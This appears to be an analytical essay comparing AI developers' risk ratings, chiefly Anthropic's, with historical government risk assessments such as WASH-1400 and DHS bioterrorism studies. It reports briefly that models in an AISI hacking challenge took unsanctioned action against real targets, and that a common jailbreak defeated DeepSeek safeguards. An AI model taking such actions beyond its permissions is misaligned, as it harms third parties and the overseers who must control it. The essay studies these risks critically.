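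According to The Next Web, Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The direct harm was probably tiny. At Righetti's central rate for science graduates, 50,000 contractors would make about one attempt every 670 years, or one every 67 years at the top of the range. This assumes that nobody took the job to get the access, which Anthropic admits an attacker probably could have done.

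Anthropic's February report listed eight ways around the safeguards, one of them redacted, but Anthropic now writes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also wrote in that report that it expected periods with its classifiers down to be rare, when one had already been going on for nine months. Anthropic acknowledges that finding one such gap makes others more likely, and it later changed the February rating from "very low" to "low". A numerical interval could have left out the same gap, but readers could have seen from a revised interval how much the discovery changed Anthropic's estimate, which they can't tell from the new wording.

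#### Misalignment

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating for a different reason. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access, and in ten runs the models took unsanctioned action against real targets. Mythos 5 took most of these actions. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when it chose the rating.

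That is a reasonable safety margin, but it makes "low" mean different things in different rows of the table. For misalignment, "low" is deliberately higher than the company's own argument implies, while for known weapons it is a corrected best guess. thezvi, who would have leaned toward "medium" for misalignment, thinks the ratings are bound to be impressionistic without strict definitions.

The calculation behind the rating has the same difficulty. Anthropic splits the risk into types of misalignment, and for each type estimates the chance that it occurs, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm that nobody prevents. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a LessWrong post, these estimates are words, and for the misalignment that Anthropic already knows about they are "high", "low" and "low". If "low" means anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two "lows"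 spans a hundredfold range, but nobody has said whether "low" means that.

#### Novel weapons

Only for novel weapons did Anthropic publish a range, and it is about as wide as Righetti's. thezvi gives the steps:

- each "threat actor" has a 1–10% chance of trying to make such a weapon;
- each attempt has a 1–10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19;
- if one succeeds, there is a 5–20% chance per decade that the weapon is used, deliberately or by accident.

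Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, as the high end of the estimates, and the low end is 1 in 20,000. thezvi asks how many threat actors the company has in mind, and the answer seems to be ten. For each actor, the three low values multiply to 1 in 200,000 and the three high values to 1 in 500, so multiplying by ten gives exactly the published range.

Anthropic expects the damage to be at least ten times that of COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. Taking COVID-19 deaths as 10 million, ten times the damage would be 100 million deaths. The long-run average is then between 500 and 200,000 deaths a year. The middle value on a logarithmic scale is 10,000, which is also the invented limit from the earlier examples. So a risk that Anthropic calls "low" could be anywhere from a twentieth of that limit to twenty times it.

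If the three ranges are independent 90% intervals of lognormal distributions, multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives too wide a range. The 90% interval for the product would run from about 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 170 per decade, with about a 0.3% chance that the true figure is above Anthropic's high end of 1 in 50. That high end is therefore very cautious, given its inputs.

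thezvi's objection is to the inputs. He thinks the high end is too low even without AI, and that the chance of success ought to depend on how much help the AI gives. The first step looks especially weak, because Anthropic's own February report cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist. Not all of them need be trying to build something worse than COVID-19. But if just one of the ten actors is certain to be trying, the middle value rises fourfold. The published steps at least let a reader work this out, which is impossible for any of the other ratings.

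#### The cost-benefit claim

Anthropic concluded in February, and again in August, that its continued development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test". The benefits it listed include discounts for nonprofits, safety methods that other companies can copy, and advice to governments. Apart from the four rated risks, the main drawback it weighed is that its progress may speed up less careful developers, an effect it calls difficult to quantify.

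Neither the risks nor the benefits are given a figure. That hardly matters if every risk is tiny, because the test is then easy to pass. But the ranges above allow for an expected toll of tens or hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, and at that level the claim needs an argument that the benefits are comparably large. Anthropic seems aware of this, since it wrote that the section on benefits may become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise. By August it had raised three of its four ratings.

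### What outside reviewers found

METR reviewed a different part of the February report, on the danger that AI could automate research and development and make technology advance too fast. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", based partly on a survey of its own staff. METR decided the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up progress before full automation. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

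Yet METR agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reaches the same conclusion. So the rating was right, as far as METR could tell, but the argument for it wasn't good enough. This supports outside review, because a reader who sees only the rating can't tell that the argument for it is weak.

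Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1, a later model, couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to make novel weapons, and outside reviewers who read the public evidence agreed. But the reviewers noted that this conclusion depended on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, of whom three assessed chemical weapons. They also estimated that in one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A test that gives a model too few resources can underestimate what it can do, so a developer can't rely on a poor result to rule out a dangerous ability.

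Anthropic hasn't disclosed any independent assessment of the weapons evidence for that model. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, has been able to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports since April 2026 but didn't request one for the August report. Anthropic did ask an instance of Mythos 5 to review the misalignment section, with access to internal messages and documents. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model called the section largely faithful but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objected that Anthropic had redacted an informative incident in full. It also revealed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company". Anthropic published all of this and called the criticisms fair. Reporting a range could have shown that senior people disagreed, which a one-word rating can't do.

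### Why developers prefer words

Anthropic gives several reasons why its test results are hard to convert into risk estimates. It doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are. Experts disagree about how much laboratory work depends on knowledge that people can't pick up from text. The tests also use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. Anthropic writes that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

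All of this is true, but it justifies giving a wide range, not omitting one. If Anthropic's staff disagree about a likelihood, reporting their lowest and highest estimates would inform readers better than the word "low", especially since readers interpret such words very differently. Secrecy isn't a good reason to omit the range either. Anthropic reasonably redacts details of its safeguards for public safety, but an attacker learns nothing useful from an estimate of 0.01% a year.

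Anthropic's choice of where to give numbers is also odd. It published a range only for novel weapons, a threat it calls "inherently uncertain". For known weapons, where it could have started from Righetti's model, it described the risk with a word instead of a number. Such estimates can't be impossible, since Anthropic writes in a footnote that it sometimes makes "rough estimates of expected damages" when choosing which threats to prioritise.

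The best defence of the current practice comes from rud.is. It describes the labels as the least interesting part of the August report and the incident write-ups as the useful part, because the write-ups contain specific claims that could turn out to be false. An eleven-month gap in the classifiers is better evidence about the safeguards than any probability Anthropic might have made up. Still, someone has to combine the incidents into a decision, and Anthropic knows more about them than any reader does.

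Developers could also help narrow the estimates. One of the two inputs with the widest ranges in Righetti's model is how many people would try to start an epidemic, and AI companies are in a better position than almost anyone to see people asking for help with it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. But it describes the most notable cases, which Anthropic says aren't typical, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. If developers published the number of accounts per million users that persistently sought help with dangerous pathogens, estimators would have a firmer basis than comparisons with presidential assassins.

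## How government reports have presented wide ranges

Governments presented uncertain risk estimates for reactor accidents, biological attacks and laboratory leaks long before AI misuse became a concern. They have mostly published evidence, test results and warnings about AI misuse, without estimating the harm numerically.

### Official reports on AI misuse

The *International AI Safety Report*, backed by some 30 governments, is the broadest official account. The first edition, from January 2025, cited a test in which, 72% of the time, experts preferred the weapons plans of OpenAI's o1 model to those of people with PhDs. It also noted that OpenAI had raised its own rating of this risk from "low" to "medium".

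More than 90 people, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the current edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They found that AI can write laboratory instructions and troubleshoot experiments, but reported "substantial uncertainty" about how much this raises the real-world risk because weapons are hard to make, according to a summary on the law blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026). The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), mentions that several companies added precautionary safeguards in 2025.

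A minister who reads the report learns that the danger is plausible and that experts are unsure how large it is. Righetti's figures of 1,200 and 305,000 deaths a year both fit that description. The report doesn't recommend a policy either, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026). There is a decent case for not giving a figure, since the 90 authors would struggle to agree on one, and a pooled figure would hide their disagreement. But the report could still have listed the published estimates side by side to show ministers how far apart they are.

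AISI mostly reports how models perform against people or other models. It has found that open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months on hacking tasks, which helps a minister judge timing but not how much damage a new ability would do.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, considered the marginal risk of models with open weights and found too little evidence either to restrict them or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it. This decision is definite enough for a minister to adopt, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, and companies can keep publishing weights while the evidence comes in.

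In 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models in the comparison. These results are useful evidence about safeguards, but they don't measure the share of harm that gets through, since many answers would be no use to an attacker.

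### The bands of the UK National Risk Register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal assessment of the country's most serious risks. It comes closer than the AI reports to giving probabilities. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method:

1. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely extremes.
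2. They estimate the chance that it happens within five years, or within two years if the risk is malicious, since malicious threats change faster.
3. They convert the chance into a score from 1 to 5.
4. They score the impact from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic"), looking at seven kinds of harm, including human welfare, the economy and security.
5. Panels of experts challenge the results.

According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, departments express likelihood as a percentage before converting it to a score, so the government has a more precise figure than the published grid shows.

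AI misuse has no position of its own on the risk grid because the government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately. Officials also have to record how chronic risks make sudden events worse, so AI would move a terrorist or cyber attack from one band of the grid to another.

Righetti's estimate shows how a wide range would fit into this system, though the comparison is loose because Righetti counts epidemics anywhere in the world and the register covers the UK. The central estimate of the chance of a lone-actor epidemic over two years with the new AI capability is about 2.1%. The 90% interval runs from 0.3% to 24%, which touches three bands. The table gives the probability that the true figure lies in each band, using lognormal curves fitted separately to the upper and lower halves of Righetti's intervals.

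| Score and band (chance over two years) | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1: under 0.2% | 37% | 2% |
| 2: 0.2–1% | 44% | 24% |
| 3: 1–5% | 17% | 45% |
| 4: 5–25% | 2% | 23% |
| 5: over 25% | Under 0.1% | 5% |

An official who used the median would give the risk with AI a score of 3, although the risk is slightly more likely to fall outside that band than within it. An official who used the mean, which is about 6% over two years, would give it a 4. A minister who saw only the score couldn't tell which figure the official had used, or that the other would have given a different score.

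The bands also hide changes in likelihood. Each middle band spans a factor of five, so a model that made an attack four times as likely might not change the attack's score, while a small increase near a boundary would. In the bottom band, even a tenfold rise might not change the score. And because malicious risks are assessed over a shorter period, a score of 3 means roughly 0.5–2.5% a year for a terrorist attack but 0.2–1% for a flood.

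The register would lose even more detail on severity, replacing Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic with one scenario and one score, presumably 5 at either end of the range. Leaving out "highly unlikely extremes" also removes the upper tail, which contributes most of the mean.

Using a single scenario for each risk stops officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). That makes sense for a register that helps hospitals, councils and businesses decide what to prepare for. But the inquiry's first report, in July 2024, recommended that the government stop relying on single scenarios and assess a wider range. The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, so most risks still have only one scenario. For its pandemic scenario, the government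 assumes that half the population falls ill, but acknowledges that the true share could be higher or lower.

### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

The best-documented case of a government publishing too narrow a range is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), or WASH-1400. Its analysts used event trees, which start with a fault such as a broken pipe and branch wherever a safety system might work or fail. They combined these with fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the parts that could have caused the failure. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and put the uncertainty in their accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way.

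The NRC's press release was much more confident than that. Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, later told Congress that the release had claimed nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities. The release put the annual chance of a reactor accident killing a given person living near a plant at one in five billion.

Members of Congress complained about the study, especially its Executive Summary, and the NRC asked seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), they wrote that they couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much.

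They had several reasons:

- The analysts had too little data for many of the inputs, and some of their statistical methods were wrong.
- They carried uncertainty through the calculation inconsistently.
- They couldn't put a figure on *common-cause failures*, where one event disables several parts that are supposed to back each other up.
- Their treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error as negligible causes of accidents was unconvincing.

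Other errors pushed the risk estimate up. The analysts had used cautious regulatory assumptions and had not accounted for operators improvising when something went wrong. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that there was no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues were harshest about the Executive Summary, by far the most widely read part. They said it described the report poorly because it underemphasized the uncertainty and the full consequences of an accident. They also found the main report so hard to follow that outside experts couldn't check it properly.

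In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stated that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. It didn't give up the method, and Hendrie's instructions still let NRC staff use the study to compare designs or safety requirements, as long as they took account of the criticisms. They couldn't use its probabilities as the main basis for a decision, or compare nuclear power with other risks without indicating the wide uncertainty. Anyone who asked for a copy of the study would get the critique with it.

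The industry's defenders mostly disputed the size of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's mean was probably 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) cites an industry report that accepted that the bounds were "perhaps understated" but objected to the word "greatly", though a factor of 13 seems large enough to justify it.

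Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, coolant leaked out and the operators misread what was happening. The study had listed small leaks and human error among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this. The NRC had spent years defending the study's estimate of total risk and had neglected its ranking of the contributors, which turned out to be more useful.

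### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

The precedent closest in subject to AI misuse is the US Department of Homeland Security's estimate of the risk from biological attacks. The department assessed 28 agents with an event tree of 17 stages, from the choice of target to the emergency response. For one agent, the tree had 192,928 possible paths. A typical path had about a one in ten billion chance of occurring and would kill tens of thousands of people or more.

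The results are classified, but their format is public. For each agent, the department gave the 5th percentile, mean and 95th percentile of expected deaths on a logarithmic scale. This format is close to ideal for a wide estimate. However, the department divided every figure by a constant so that the 28 means added up to one, and did not report the constant.

Suppose three agents have expected tolls of 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 deaths. Dividing each by the total gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detection then cuts every toll to a third, these fractions stay the same, so nobody could use them to decide whether the detectors were worth buying or whether the total exceeded any limit.

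The department had commissioned a review from the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies (and unrelated to the NRC). In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the reviewers objected strongly to this step. They guessed that the department had meant well and wanted to make the numbers less stark, but they concluded that the division "damages the results irreparably" for decisions about managing risk.

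The reviewers also found an error in the department's formula for the expected number of attacks. If attackers have a chance λ of succeeding again after each successful attack before anyone stops them, the expected number is 1 + λ + λ² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − λ). The department had used 1 + λ ÷ (1 + λ)². When λ is 0.9, a value the reviewers chose for illustration, the correct answer is 10, but the department's formula gives 1.25. A later correction by the department's contractor gave 91. For small values of λ, the error almost disappears. At 0.1, the correct answer is 1.11 and the department's formula gives 1.08.

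#### Should attackers' choices be an input?

The main dispute was about how to model the attackers. The department had asked experts how likely terrorists were to choose each agent and target, and put the answers into the tree as fixed probabilities. The reviewers thought these probabilities should be outputs of the analysis, because terrorists observe the defences and pick whatever suits their goals. In the department's model, terrorists would be no more likely to choose an agent if it turned out to be far deadlier than anyone had thought.

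The Department of Homeland Security replied in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It argued that the intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It said that modelling terrorists as always finding the deadliest option would amount to worst-case planning, since real terrorists don't have the models to identify it. It added that a simpler analysis, run in parallel, had confirmed 75–80% of the rankings, and that the only genuine mathematical mistake had not affected the results.

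Both sides are partly right, and Righetti's model has the same weakness as the department's. Righetti's attempt rates are inputs, so they don't change when a widely reported attack inspires imitators or when a company blocks one route and leaves another open. The department's best argument is also weaker now than in 2008, because an AI system that can help novices plan an attack may also give terrorists the means to compare their options.

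#### Should experts give ranges at all?

The National Research Council's advice on uncertainty is surprising compared with that of Lewis and colleagues. The department had asked experts for a range around each probability and run 500 simulations. The council recommended asking for a single probability instead, arguing that the ranges made no difference to the result.

That is correct for expected deaths. Someone who thinks an attack is equally likely to have a 1% or a 9% chance should expect the same number of deaths as someone who is sure the chance is 5%. Across several steps, this holds only if the errors at different steps are independent. But the range matters to a decision-maker who compares an upper bound with a limit, or who wonders whether more research might change the decision. The reviewers thought nobody was using the department's results for decisions of that kind.

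The final review recommended against using the assessment for decisions until the Department of Homeland Security had corrected it. The department objected that an interim review had found its methods mostly consistent with accepted practice. It continued the work and promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in its updates, which came every two years.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, made the more basic criticism that the department's assessments didn't indicate how worried people should be about bioterrorism compared with other threats. Even with the constant restored, a ranking of 28 agents can't show this unless someone has estimated the other threats in the same way.

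### The Kansas laboratory: from 70% to 0.11%

In the late 2000s the Department of Homeland Security planned a laboratory in Manhattan, Kansas, in the middle of cattle country, to study foot-and-mouth disease and other dangerous animal diseases. Congress withheld the construction money until the department had assessed the risk of a pathogen escaping and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

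The data and methods of the department's 2010 assessment implied a 70% chance that an escape of the foot-and-mouth virus would cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. The reviewers found the assessment inadequate and said it might have underestimated the risk. Congress told the department to redo it. The 2012 version put the chance of an escape over 50 years at 0.11%, or one in 46,000 a year. The earlier 70% equals about one in 42 a year, so the estimate fell roughly a thousandfold in two years.

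The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) attributed part of the fall in the estimate to a better building design, but judged that questionable assumptions had made the new figure artificially low. The department assumed, with little justification, that workers would make several times fewer mistakes than similarly skilled people elsewhere. It treated events as independent when one could make another more likely. It also called its input values conservative when they looked optimistic.

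When an estimate multiplies a chain of inputs, random errors partly cancel, but errors in the same direction compound. Six inputs could each be three times too low without any of them looking unreasonable by itself. The result would be 729 times too low, which is most of the gap between the two Kansas estimates.

The department also concluded that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause an escape than everyday operations, which implied that the chance of an escape through human error or faulty equipment was about one in a million a year. The reviewers found that such a low risk was inconsistent with experience of most complex industrial systems. They also thought the department had overestimated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes, perhaps by several orders of magnitude.

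The National Research Council's reviewers wrote that the department's treatment of uncertainty led to "a false sense of precision". They found that, except in the section on how an epidemic would spread, the department had considered only random variation and not its own lack of knowledge. It also hadn't properly tested how the answer changed with other assumptions. A reader who saw only the 2012 figure couldn't have known that the department's previous estimate was hundreds of times higher. When an estimate has no interval, or one that looks too narrow, the gap between successive estimates of the same risk is a useful check.

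The reviewers declined to decide whether the laboratory was safe enough. Their chair, Greg Baecher, said this was a political or policy decision that depended on how much risk people would accept (KCUR, 2012). They also warned readers not to conclude that the building was badly designed, since the plans seemed sound. The $1.14 billion project was stalled at the time, but the government eventually built the laboratory and held the opening ceremony in 2023. Nobody had produced a risk figure that the reviewers trusted, but they had identified what would lower the risk, such as staff training, early detection of outbreaks and steady funding.

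### The pathogen study of 2016

The absolute estimates were even further apart in the next big dispute, over experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used one set of accident data to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that a year of such work in one laboratory would start a pandemic. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory did the work, replied in 2015 that a pandemic was likely less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than three million.

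After the US government paused its funding for some of these experiments, the National Institutes of Health hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's 2016 study concentrated on relative risk, or how much more dangerous an altered virus would be than the natural strain in the same kind of laboratory.

Comparing two strains by the ratio of their risks removes the most disputed number, the chance of escape from the laboratory, if it is the same for both. People whose estimates of that chance differ by a factor of a million can therefore still agree that a change that helps a virus spread between people is far more worrying than one that doesn't.

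The ratio doesn't measure how safe it was to keep the natural strain in a laboratory, and ten times a negligible risk may still be negligible. But the government's biosecurity advisers didn't need to know this to sort the experiments. In 2016 they concluded that only a small subset was risky enough to need extra oversight. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for that subset.

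### Which forms held up, and where AI is different

Relative comparisons did best under review if the reference was visible. The NRC kept using them after it withdrew its support for the total figure, and Gryphon's were enough to sort experiments. The bioterrorism assessment was also relative, but it failed because the department hid the reference. The worst failures were total figures reported with too little uncertainty, such as "one in five billion" in 1975 and 0.11% in 2012. Both errors were hard to detect because reviewers couldn't follow some of the calculations.

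None of the reviewers told an agency to stop estimating. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to use its method more widely and faster. Where data were missing, they wanted analysts to map how accidents could happen, give bounds if possible and state the limits of their knowledge, without having to produce a number. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already shown.

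Some of that experience has since accumulated, with one core melt at US commercial plants in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At the 1975 rate of one in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22%, so the central estimate may have been too low but isn't refuted. Learning that much took half a century of operation with good records. There will be no comparable record for checking estimates of AI-assisted bioterrorism, and the models they describe will be obsolete within a year or two.

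The moving baseline is a particular problem for relative risk. A natural virus strain stays the same while analysts study the altered one, but the tools available to an attacker without a new AI model keep improving, partly because of previous models. An estimate of "seven times riskier" means little a year later unless the estimator dates the baseline and says which models it includes. If each of five releases doubled the risk compared with the one before, the risk would rise 32-fold, although no single comparison would look alarming.

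Attackers also adapt, unlike pumps and valves, so the ranking of AI misuse risks may be less stable than that of reactor accidents. A safeguard against one kind of attack may push people towards another that the estimator had ranked low.

The reviews also had more power than any review of AI developers' risk estimates. Congress blocked the Kansas laboratory's funding until independent experts had read the assessment, and blocked it again when the experts rejected the assessment. Anthropic's Risk Reports don't delay a release.
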